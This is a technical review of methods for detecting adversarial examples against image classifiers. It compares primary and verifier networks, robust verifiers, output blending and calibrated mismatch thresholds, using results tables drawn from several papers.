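*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for this general approach. Its Prediction Inconsistency Detector compares the primary network with a single verifier and needs no examples of attacks for training. The default verifier is ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The primary networks, VGG19 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet, are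 convolutional instead.

Han and colleagues tested four mismatch scores. The table shows each score's average AUC over ten attack settings on CIFAR-10, first with an ordinary VGG19 as the primary network and then with an adversarially trained one.

| Mismatch score | Ordinary primary | Adversarially trained primary |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the verifier's probability for the primary's label | 0.993 | 0.993 |
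| The primary's probability for its own label minus the verifier's | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| Total difference in probability over the primary's top three labels | 0.988 | 0.778 |
| Total difference in probability over all labels | 0.990 | 0.789 |

All four scores work well with an ordinary primary network. Adversarial training makes a network less confident on both clean and attacked images. Its probabilities then differ more from the verifier's on clean images and less on attacked ones, which weakens any score that uses those probabilities. The first score uses only the label from the primary network, so the loss of confidence does not affect it. Han and colleagues used this score in their detector.

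The ten settings include PGD and AutoAttack with limits of 1/255 and 8/255, two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DeepFool. The other three do not need the primary network's internal details. Square uses only its output probabilities, Triangle Attack uses only its labels, and VNI-FGSM builds the adversarial image on a substitute network and relies on it to fool the primary network too. VNI-FGSM was the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.970 for the ordinary primary network and 0.949 for the adversarially trained one.

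On ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.983 with an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.968 with an adversarially trained one. Han and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate such as 5%, but they report only AUCs. Given the average AUCs for ordinary primary networks, the lower bound derived earlier guarantees detection of at least 86% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet at 5% false alarms. At 1%, it guarantees only 29% on CIFAR-10 and gives no guarantee on ImageNet. Actual detection rates could be much higher.

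ViT-L/16 is not strictly a matched verifier, because it is more accurate than the primary networks. On CIFAR-10 it is 98.35% accurate, compared with 92.21% for the ordinary VGG19, a gap of −6.1 points. The two networks must therefore give different labels on at least 6.1% of clean inputs. The adversarially trained VGG19 is only 74.19% accurate, which raises the minimum to 24.2%.

The AUCs may not reflect most of these mismatches. Han and colleagues attacked only images that the primary network classified correctly. If they selected their clean images the same way, the test leaves out the clean inputs on which a more accurate verifier is most likely to disagree. In use, the verifier would often confidently and correctly label images that the adversarially trained VGG19 gets wrong, and those images would score about as high as attacks. To keep false alarms below 5% of all clean inputs, a designer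 would have to set the threshold above many of these scores and would probably miss many attacks. This problem would not arise if the designer counted false alarms only over clean inputs that the primary network classifies correctly.

Han and colleagues also tried two other kinds of verifier. One is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text and can classify images without further training on the task. The other is a convolutional network with adversarial training, using ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ConvNeXt-S for ImageNet.

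| Data set | Verifier | Verifier's clean accuracy | AUC, ordinary primary | AUC, adversarially trained primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 98.35% | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | Not reported | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34, adversarially trained | 83.44% | 0.951 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | Not reported | 0.983 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S, adversarially trained | Not reported | 0.969 | 0.951 |
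| ImageNet | CLIP | Not reported | 0.953 | 0.943 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the view that an accurate verifier is better. The adversarially trained ResNet34 is 8.8 points less accurate than the ordinary VGG19 and has the lowest AUC. It does worst against the weakest attacks, with an AUC of 0.882 for PGD at 1/255 and 0.966 at 8/255. At 1/255, PGD fooled the VGG19 on only 38% of images. Those images were probably difficult even before the attack, so a less accurate verifier may already have been unsure about them.

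For ImageNet, Han and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt's lead over CLIP to its higher accuracy on clean images, which should lower their mismatch scores. This explanation is plausible, but the two verifiers differ in other ways. ConvNeXt had adversarial training, which could raise its scores on attacked images. It is also a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labelled images, whereas the CLIP model is a transformer that classified ImageNet images without being trained on those labelled examples. CLIP's probabilities may also spread differently over the 1,000 classes, which would affect the score even if its top labels were equally accurate.

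ViT-L/16 likewise differs from the other verifiers in size and training as well as accuracy. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of accuracy, which would require varying the verifier's accuracy while keeping its architecture and training method fixed.

The results are much worse against an adaptive attack. Han and colleagues used PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to push both networks towards the same wrong label, weighting the two equally.

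| Data set | Primary network | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.581 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 0.997 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 0.962 | 0.860 |

The detector is little better than chance with an ordinary primary network on CIFAR-10. Adversarially training the primary network prevents much of the drop but lowers its clean accuracy from 92.21% to 74.19%. Han and colleagues call the attack idealised because it requires full knowledge of both networks.

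XEnsemble has a similar weakness. Wei and Liu measured the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks that their CIFAR-10 system corrected or flagged. The share was 96% when the attacker knew only the primary network. When the attacker also knew two of the five verifiers, it fell to 61% for a fixed team and 84% for a team drawn at random for each input. When the attacker knew all the networks, it was zero for both kinds of team.

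### Whether different architectures fail differently

The case for matched accuracy depends on attacks not transferring between the two networks. One objection is that networks with similar accuracy, trained on the same images, are likely to share weaknesses even if their architectures differ. For example, Han and colleagues used PGD to alter images so that an ordinary VGG19 mislabelled them as "airplane". An ordinary ResNet34 also gave "airplane" a high probability, so a detector based on their mismatch would have missed many of these attacks. ViT-L/16, CLIP and an adversarially trained ResNet34 gave the label a low probability.

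This result seems to conflict with that of Monteiro and colleagues, who also paired a VGG with a ResNet and reported detection rates of 91% to 97% on CIFAR-10. The strength of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Monteiro and colleagues stopped increasing the distortion as soon as the target network made a mistake, which leaves an image just across the boundary between two classes. PGD with a limit of 8/255 can push an image much further into the wrong class, where a second network is more likely to misclassify it the same way.

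Wei and Liu report transfer rates for single verifiers. They count an untargeted adversarial input as transferred if both networks give the same wrong label, and a targeted one if the verifier gives the attacker's chosen label. The detection rate from comparing labels alone is therefore one minus the transfer rate. The ranges below cover their five ResNet verifiers, with a DenseNet as the primary network.

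| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share that transfers | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 35% to 44% | 56% to 65% |
| BIM, untargeted | 20% to 28% | 72% to 80% |
| PGD, untargeted | 12% to 17% | 83% to 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), aimed at the most likely wrong class | 10% to 11% | 89% to 90% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), aimed at the least likely class | 0% to 3% | 97% to 100% |

Each attack started from only 100 images, so small differences mean little. But a single matched verifier clearly misses a large share of the simpler untargeted attacks, even though the attacker did not try to fool it. Combining a low-kappa team of three ResNets with the DenseNet reduced the transfer rate to 24% for FGSM, 12% for BIM and 7% for PGD. Using several matched verifiers can therefore make up for some of the weaknesses they share, but this requires running more networks.

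A larger change in architecture appears to help more. Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Having Second Thoughts?*, tested a check that classifies each image twice. The first classifier labels the whole image. Two segmentation models, which locate objects in images, then find the region that matches the label, and a second classifier labels a crop of that region. The system rejects the first label if the two labels differ or if it finds no matching region.

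Lee and Vijayan attacked ImageNet images with AutoAttack and measured the share that the system rejected. When one convolutional network made both predictions, the system rejected 22% to 51% of attacks. It rejected 71% to 85% with two different convolutional networks, and 83% to 92% when one of the two was a vision transformer. Cropping the image also disrupts the attack, so these rates would not apply to two networks that see the same input. Still, the gain from changing the second classifier supports the argument for using different architectures.

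The transformer also rejected 88% of attacks when it made both predictions itself, so some of the gain may come from how transformers respond to cropped images. The method did poorly on clean images. In the version that blanks out everything except the object, a single classifier gave the same label both times on only 64% to 80% of clean images, depending on the classifier and the group of images.

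Some evidence counts against choosing very different architectures. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, with segmentation models, which outline them. They attacked one model in each pair with PGD on 1,000 road-scene images and measured how many objects the two models agreed on. Across 30 pairs, the AUC was always above 0.85 and usually above 0.95. Pairs with similar architectures agreed most on clean images. Attacks also transferred more easily between them, yet their agreement on attacked images fell furthest, in some cases to zero.

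Attacks could transfer and still be easy to detect because these models output many objects per image. An attack on one detector made it report many more false objects than the segmentation model did, so both models failed, but in visibly different ways. A classifier outputs only one label, so two classifiers have fewer ways to fail differently, particularly with only ten classes. The result therefore does not show that similar classifiers make good pairs. It does illustrate a drawback of different architectures that should also apply to classifiers, which is that models with less in common tend to agree less on clean inputs. Matching the models' accuracies removes the minimum disagreement caused by the accuracy gap, but not this extra disagreement.

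### Why keep the less accurate network?

A second objection is that if the verifier is more accurate than the primary network, a designer could discard the primary network. Suppose the verifier, ViT-L/16, labels 98.35% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and the primary network, VGG19, labels 92.21% correctly. With plain label comparison, the system outputs only VGG19's labels, so it can label at most 92.21% of clean images correctly. ViT-L/16 alone would label 98.35% correctly and reject none.

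One reply is that the more accurate network may need too much computation to run on every input. This holds only if the system uses the verifier selectively. A camera might run a small network on every frame and send a frame to a larger network only before an important decision. If both networks run on every input, keeping the small one adds computation. Lee and Vijayan similarly suggest reserving a second classifier for high-stakes problems that justify the extra resources.

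Another reply is that the operator may not be free to change the primary network. The detector of Han and colleagues needs only the primary network's label, so it can check a classifier that a supplier offers as a closed service. Monteiro and colleagues also leave the primary network unmodified, as do Wei and Liu. But an operator who can run a more accurate verifier could ignore the supplier's label and use the verifier's. The reply is convincing only if the operator must keep the original label, for example because a regulator approved that particular network or because other software depends on it.

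The primary network may also be worth keeping for security, since an attacker who faces two networks has to fool both in the same way. Replacing VGG19 with ViT-L/16 would leave a single target, and transformers are also vulnerable to direct attack. Keeping both networks helps against an attacker who knows only the primary network, but the adaptive result on CIFAR-10 suggests that it helps little against one who knows both.

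These problems don't arise when the verifier only equals the primary network's accuracy, because replacing the primary network with the verifier would gain nothing on clean inputs. Monteiro and colleagues point out that the designer could instead combine the two networks' predictions to improve accuracy on clean inputs. The designer would have to train two good networks for the same task and run both.

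## The case for a less accurate verifier that resists attack

A verifier is useful only on inputs that fool the primary network. Two ordinary networks often fail on the same attacked inputs, so some designers choose a verifier that resists attack, even if it makes more mistakes on clean inputs. Because the system never outputs the verifier's label, those mistakes cause false alarms but not wrong answers. The lower clean accuracy is worth accepting if the extra false alarms do less harm than the additional attacks it catches would have done.

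The argument also applies to attackers who know both networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when someone attacks it directly within a set perturbation limit. If a verifier's robust accuracy is 70%, then for seven images in ten the attack found no permitted change that makes the verifier err. On those images, any permitted change that fools the primary network should produce a mismatch. An ordinary network often has a robust accuracy of zero, and in that case it gives no such assurance, however accurate it is on clean images.

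### Why resistance tends to lower clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally likely. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η for one label and −η for the other.

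Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise from 1 to 0.01, a third of η, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06, or 2η, can move the mean of the weak features from one label's value to the other's. Their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The same change is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

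Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

When p is 95%, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and one with 96% clean accuracy on at most 76%.

The limit arises because the attack makes common inputs look like rare ones. On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and only the weak features point to the right label. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. On the other 95% of inputs, the strong feature is right, but the attack makes the weak features point to the wrong label. These inputs now look just like the rare ones, so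 the classifier still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

In this task, a designer could use the average of the weak features as the primary network and the strong feature as the verifier. Comparing their labels would flag about 5% of clean inputs and 95% of successful attacks, even if the attacker knew about the verifier. If the verifier also relied on the weak features, it would raise almost no false alarms but miss almost every attack. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that attacks may transfer between ordinary classifiers because those classifiers rely on the same weak features.

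Tsipras and colleagues built the conflict between accuracy and robustness into their data, so real images may not show it. They acknowledge that a classifier might be both accurate and robust on real tasks, as people seem to be. In their experiments with images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full training sets.

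### What today's robust networks would cost in false alarms

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank published networks in *RobustBench* by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes adversarial training as still one of the most effective methods on this benchmark. The table pairs an ordinary network from RobustBench with the most robust network overall, and separately with the most robust network of the same architecture. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

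| Primary network (clean accuracy) | Verifier (clean accuracy) | Verifier's robust accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%) | WideResNet-94-16 (93.68%) | 73.71% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%) | WideResNet-28-10 (92.16%) | 67.73% | 2.62 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 (76.52%) | Swin-L (78.62%) | 59.68% | −2.10 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 (76.52%) | ResNet-50 (64.02%) | 34.96% | 12.50 |

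The two networks must disagree on a share of clean inputs at least as large as their accuracy gap, which is 1.1% for the first pair. In return, the verifier withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% of images. Even if the primary network classifies all of the other 26.29% correctly, comparing labels would detect at least 72% of successful attacks within the limit. This holds even when the attacker knows both networks, provided AutoAttack found all of the verifier's weaknesses.

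The actual false-alarm rate for that pair would probably be well above 1.1%. Given the two error rates, it could be as high as 11.5%, and even networks of the same design, trained separately, disagree on more than 1.1% of CIFAR-10 images.

The gap is also small partly because the ordinary networks in the table are old. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures the clean accuracy that robust networks give up, uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 99.44% accuracy as its reference. The WideResNet-94-16 is 5.76 points less accurate than that classifier. If the classifier were the primary network, nearly every mismatch would come from the verifier's mistakes, because the primary network would rarely make any, and the mismatch rate would be between 5.8% and 6.9%. On ImageNet, the robust Swin-L is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, but it would disagree with a primary network of 90% accuracy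 on at least 11.4% of clean images.

Designers do not always have to give up clean accuracy for more resistance. In late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy, and the current leader is better on both. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how large a change the network must resist. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the most robust CIFAR-10 network has 95.54% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. But under the L-infinity limit, *VanillaBench* finds that adversarially trained networks have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

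Ordinary changes in the images can widen the gap much further. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, and three adversarially trained ones were between 22.0% and 38.8% accurate. As a verifier for the ordinary network, even the best of these three would raise false alarms on at least 35.6% of the foggy images. Adversarial training helps on average across the set of distortions that includes fog, so a designer would need to measure mismatches under the conditions the system will operate in.

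A weaker verifier also limits how many correct labels the system can give. If the system flags every mismatch, it accepts a correct label only when both networks are right, so on clean inputs it never gives more correct labels than the verifier would alone. With the WideResNet-94-16 as verifier, that limit is 93.68%, and the primary network's extra accuracy is lost unless a person or a slower check correctly labels the flagged inputs. A designer without such a fallback could use the robust network alone, but would lose the pair's warning about attacks that do not fool both networks in the same way.

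### A verifier trained on attacks against both networks

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) designed a verifier to resist attackers who target both networks. They started with an exact copy of the primary network, which had no accuracy gap and detected nothing. They then kept the primary network fixed and trained the copy on images designed to attack both networks.

To make each training image, they take a clean image x with the correct label y and choose a wrong label r. PGD then looks for an altered image u, within 8/255 of the original, that minimises

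L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 × G(u, r).

Here f is the primary network and g is the verifier. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when a network gives a label a high probability. The first term pushes the primary network towards the wrong label, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label.

The third term, G, makes the altered image look normal inside the primary network. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 internal activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial inputs aimed at it. The typical values of these activations on genuine images form the class's "signature". G is small when the altered image's activations are close to the signature of the wrong class and far from those of the other classes.

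The verifier then learns by minimising

L(g(x), y) + 1.5 × L(g(u), y) + 0.5 × KL(f(x), g(x)).

The first two terms train the verifier to label both the clean and the altered image correctly. The KL term measures how far its probabilities on the clean image differ from the primary network's. Minimizing this difference is a form of distillation (training one network to reproduce another's outputs) and should reduce disagreement on clean inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far test the verifier after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the highest equally weighted average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

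The signatures are no longer needed once the verifier is in use. The mismatch score is one minus the verifier's probability for the primary network's label. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. The main tests used ResNet-18 for both networks and three data sets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger images of objects in ten classes). For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far made 1,000 adversarial images that caused the primary network to predict a chosen wrong label and were also designed to lower the mismatch score. The table gives averages over three training runs.

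| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary network's clean accuracy | 93.43% | 96.13% | 73.37% |
| Verifier's clean accuracy | 85.70% | 93.17% | 68.30% |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 7.73 | 2.96 | 5.07 |
| False-alarm rate at the chosen thresholds | 5.55% | 5.13% | 5.32% |
| PGD: detection at 1% false alarms | 21.53% | 24.80% | 28.97% |
| PGD: detection at 5% false alarms | 38.83% | 41.73% | 46.90% |
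| Carlini-Wagner (L2): detection at 5% false alarms | 2.73% | 2.37% | 62.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate is lower than the accuracy gap, which plain label comparison could not achieve. The thresholds are high enough that the system accepts some inputs even when the two labels differ, including at least 2.2% of clean inputs. The system also accepts and correctly labels at least 87.9% of clean inputs, more than the verifier would label correctly by itself. The pair therefore keeps some of the primary network's extra accuracy here, but the high thresholds also let more attacks through.

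The size of the gap does not predict how well the detector works across the three data sets. CIFAR-10 has the widest gap and the lowest detection rate against PGD. SVHN has the narrowest gap, but STL-10 has the highest detection rate. The CIFAR-10 rate had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across training runs, so its difference from SVHN could be chance. The data sets also differ in image size and difficulty, so this comparison cannot show how changing the gap alone would affect detection.

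Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second verifier without the signature term, setting the weight on G to zero and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. They report that its clean accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 and, by a smaller amount, on SVHN, but do not give the figures. Its AUC against PGD rose from 79.1% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.5% to 85.5% on SVHN. The share of CIFAR-10 attacks that passed the detector fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. Both verifiers used thresholds aimed at 5% false alarms, so the less accurate one caught more attacks at about the same false-alarm rate.

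This is the most direct evidence that giving up clean accuracy can improve detection. However, it compares only two settings, and because the accuracy figures are missing, we can't tell how many points of clean accuracy were given up for the improvement. Another test on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture, DenseNet121, showed the same pattern, but in a single training run.

Two other experiments help separate useful losses of accuracy from wasteful ones. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the training on attacked images, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and 99.8% of attacks passed. An AUC near zero means that attacked images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones. The verifier began as a copy of the primary network and, without this training, never learned to resist attack, so an attacker could easily make it support the wrong label. When the researchers removed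 distillation instead, the verifier lost clean accuracy but the AUC stayed about the same. Low clean accuracy alone therefore does not show that a verifier resists attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested four detectors that use only the primary network's confidence or internal activations, and aimed a separate attack at each. On CIFAR-10, all four had AUCs of about 3% or less, compared with 79.1% for the verifier. The test did not include an existing adversarially trained network as the verifier, so it doesn't show whether the special training is better than choosing a strong network from RobustBench. In tests by Han and colleagues, adversarially trained networks did worse than a vision transformer against attackers who ignored the verifier.

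The verifier's resistance also depends on the kind of attack. It performed almost equally well against PGD and two attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 38.6% and 39.0% of each at a 5% false-alarm rate. But these attacks are closely related and all use an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had an L2 limit of 3.0, the detector failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At the chosen thresholds, it flagged 4.4% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, less than its 5.55% false-alarm rate on clean images.

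The AUC of 64.5% on CIFAR-10 understates this failure. Most attacked images scored higher than a typical clean image, but nearly all stayed below the threshold.

Image size may explain much of the better result on STL-10. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training limit of 8/255 per value amounts to an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the L2 attack limit of 3.0 allowed larger changes than any in the verifier's training. A full-size STL-10 image has 96 × 96 pixels with three color values each, or 27,648 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict. If so, the verifier failed on the other two data sets at least partly because the changes were larger, and not only because the distance measure was different. Training on larger L2 attacks might help, but could also lower clean accuracy further.

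### Pairing an ordinary network with a robust one

A verifier can resist attack without adversarial training. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) pairs two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the second trained on images whose pixels were shuffled within small blocks using a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot easily work out how a change to the original image will affect this second network. On clean images, the ordinary network was 95.2% accurate and the key-based one 91.6%, a gap of 3.6 points.

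Osakabe and colleagues trained a detector on the combined raw output scores of both networks to separate clean from attacked images. They trained and tested it separately for each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network's accuracy | Robust network's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 0.805 |
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.0% | 91.1% | 0.952 |
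| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 0.952 |

The detector works best when an attack fools the ordinary network and leaves the robust one largely unaffected. FGSM was the hardest attack to detect, which Osakabe and colleagues attribute to its weakness. The ordinary network still classified more than half of the FGSM images correctly, so the two networks often agreed. The test counted these failed attacks as adversarial, so a test limited to successful attacks would probably have given a higher AUC.

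The robust network's 88.2% accuracy under PGD is far above 73.71%, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for the same perturbation limit. This suggests the attacks were not aimed at the key-based network with full knowledge of its key. Its resistance may disappear if the key leaks, whereas adversarial training doesn't depend on a secret. The detector also needs representative examples of attacks to train on. After training on the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, it classified 96.1% of inputs correctly in the PGD test but only 55.3% in the FGSM test.

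*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair but does not raise an alarm when the networks disagree. It builds on the observation that ordinary and adversarially trained networks rely on different features, so each stays fairly accurate on attacks made against the other. The method first alters the input slightly to push both networks towards the ordinary network's label. If they then agree, the system accepts that label; otherwise, it uses the adversarially trained network's original label.

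The first step could reduce the false alarms caused by an accuracy gap. Nirala and colleagues found that the two networks agree more often when a small change pushes the input towards its correct class. If only the robust network misclassifies a clean image, the ordinary network's label is correct, and pushing the image towards that label may bring the robust network into agreement. After an attack on the ordinary network, the push is towards a wrong label and should produce agreement less often. The method targets black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the system or attack a substitute network but can't inspect the system's own networks.

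### Blending the two outputs

A designer who runs both an ordinary and a robust network can also combine their probabilities and output a single label. Suppose the ordinary network has a weight of 30% and the robust one 70%. On a clean photograph of a cat, the ordinary network gives 99% to "cat", while the robust one gives 45% to "dog" and 40% to "cat". Comparing the two labels would raise a false alarm, but the weighted average gives about 58% to "cat" and at most 32% to "dog", so the system outputs the correct label.

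On an attacked panda, the ordinary network might give 99% to "gibbon", while the robust one gives 60% to "panda" and 5% to "gibbon". The blend gives at least 42% to "panda" and only 33% to "gibbon", so it again outputs the correct label. With equal weights, the blend would output "gibbon", so the choice of weights is critical. The method works best if the robust network is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

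RobustBench includes two such systems, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS. Adaptive smoothing uses a third network to help mix the outputs of the other two. MixedNUTS combines the outputs with a nonlinear formula and needs no further training. The table compares each system with the most robust single network that has the same architecture as the system's robust network, using figures from Croce and colleagues.

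| Data set | System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 alone | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L alone | 78.62% | 59.68% |
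| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS is nearly eight points more accurate on clean images than the robust network alone and less than one point worse under attack. Adaptive smoothing gains ten points on clean images but loses about four under attack. Both recover much of the clean accuracy that a robust network loses, and neither raises any false alarms.

However, a blend also gives no warning when it fails. Under AutoAttack, MixedNUTS outputs the wrong label for 30% of CIFAR-10 images, and the operator cannot tell which ones. A detector could withhold some of those labels, which helps if someone can review the flagged inputs. In a system that must always answer immediately, a blend makes better use of the same two networks, but the operator must replace the primary network's output, which is not always possible. The operator could also use the blend's label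 and flag inputs on which its two networks disagree, but this would bring back the false alarms from the accuracy gap.

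## The case for graded scores with thresholds set on clean data

Plain label comparison raises the same alarm whether the verifier scores the primary network's label just below its own or gives it almost no probability. With a graded mismatch score and a suitable threshold, the system can let small mismatches pass, such as a verifier scoring "dog" slightly above "cat", and still flag a "gibbon" label that the verifier scores near zero. A less accurate verifier may then raise fewer false alarms than its accuracy gap implies, as the verifier in *Learning to Verify* did on CIFAR-10.

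The argument depends on why the two networks disagree. On a clean input, the primary network is usually right. A weaker verifier that gets the input wrong is often uncertain between labels, so it still gives the correct one a sizeable probability. On an attacked input, the primary network's label is wrong because the attacker chose changes that exploit that particular network. A verifier that resists those changes should give that label little or no probability. When the networks disagree, the verifier should therefore tend to give the primary network's label more probability on clean inputs than on attacked ones.

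### Four ways to score a disagreement

Suppose the two networks classify a photograph of a cat and an attacked copy of it, with only three possible labels.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, primary network | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Clean photograph, verifier | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Attacked copy, primary network | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| Attacked copy, verifier | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The two networks' labels differ on both images, so comparing labels cannot tell the images apart. The next table applies four scores to them. For each class, p is the primary network's probability and q is the verifier's. The last score needs several verifiers, so suppose the designer has made ten pruned copies of the primary network (with most of the connections removed). Three of these verifiers reject "cat" on the clean photograph, and nine reject "fox" on the attacked copy.

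| Score | Calculation | Range | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the verifier's probability for the primary's label | 1 − q for that label | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| L1 distance | Sum of the absolute differences between p and q | 0 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| KL divergence | Sum of p × ln(p/q) | 0 upwards | 0.55 | 2.39 |
| Label change rate | Share of copies that give a different label | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

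For the clean photograph, the L1 distance is 0.50 + 0.42 + 0.08 = 1.00, and the KL divergence is 0.73 − 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.55. All four scores are higher for the attacked copy, so a threshold between a score's clean and attacked values, such as 0.8 for the first score, flags only the attacked copy.

The first three scores rank inputs in the same order when the primary network gives its label 100% probability, because the L1 distance is then 2 × (1 − q) and the KL divergence is −ln q. They therefore detect the same attacks at any given false-alarm rate. Their rankings differ only when the primary network is unsure, as the adversarially trained ones were in the tests by Han and colleagues.

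The scores also need different information. The L1 distance and KL divergence require the primary network's full list of probabilities, while the first score requires only its label. The label change rate requires no probabilities from any network, but the designer has to run many copies to get a finely graded result.

A graded score can also flag inputs on which the labels match. With the first score and K classes, if the labels differ, the verifier gives some other label at least as much probability as the primary's label, so q is at most 50% and the score is at least 0.5. If the labels match, q is the verifier's largest probability, so it is at least 1/K and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. With ten classes, a threshold below 0.5 therefore flags every mismatch and some matches, while a threshold of 0.9 or more flags only mismatches. A designer can set the threshold to be stricter or more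 lenient than label comparison.

### Setting the threshold

The standard procedure uses no attacks.

1. Set aside a calibration set of clean inputs that neither network saw in training.
2. Run both networks on each input and compute its score. This does not require correct labels.
3. Choose a permitted false-alarm rate, alpha, and find the (1 − alpha) quantile of the scores. With 1,000 inputs and an alpha of 5%, this is the value that only the 50 highest scores exceed.
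4. In use, flag any input whose score exceeds that value.

A designer can also set a separate threshold for each label the primary network gives, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do. The threshold for "cat" comes only from calibration inputs that the primary network labels "cat". This helps when the verifier is much less reliable on some classes than on others. Suppose a shared threshold of 0.90 flags 9% of clean "cat" images and 1% of clean "truck" images, for an average of 5% if the two classes are equally common. Setting the false alarm rate to 5% for each class might raise the "cat" threshold to 0.97 and lower the "truck" threshold to 0.40. False alarms would no longer fall mainly on cats, and the detector would catch an attack that produces "truck" with a score of 0.70, which the shared threshold missed.

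However, with class-specific thresholds, an attack that produces "cat" with a score of 0.95 now escapes detection. These thresholds therefore improve detection only if enough attacks produce labels on which the verifier is reliable, and an attacker who can choose which wrong label to produce would choose "cat". Class-specific thresholds also need more data. With 1,000 classes and 50,000 calibration images, each class has about 50 images, so a 5% threshold depends on only two or three of them.

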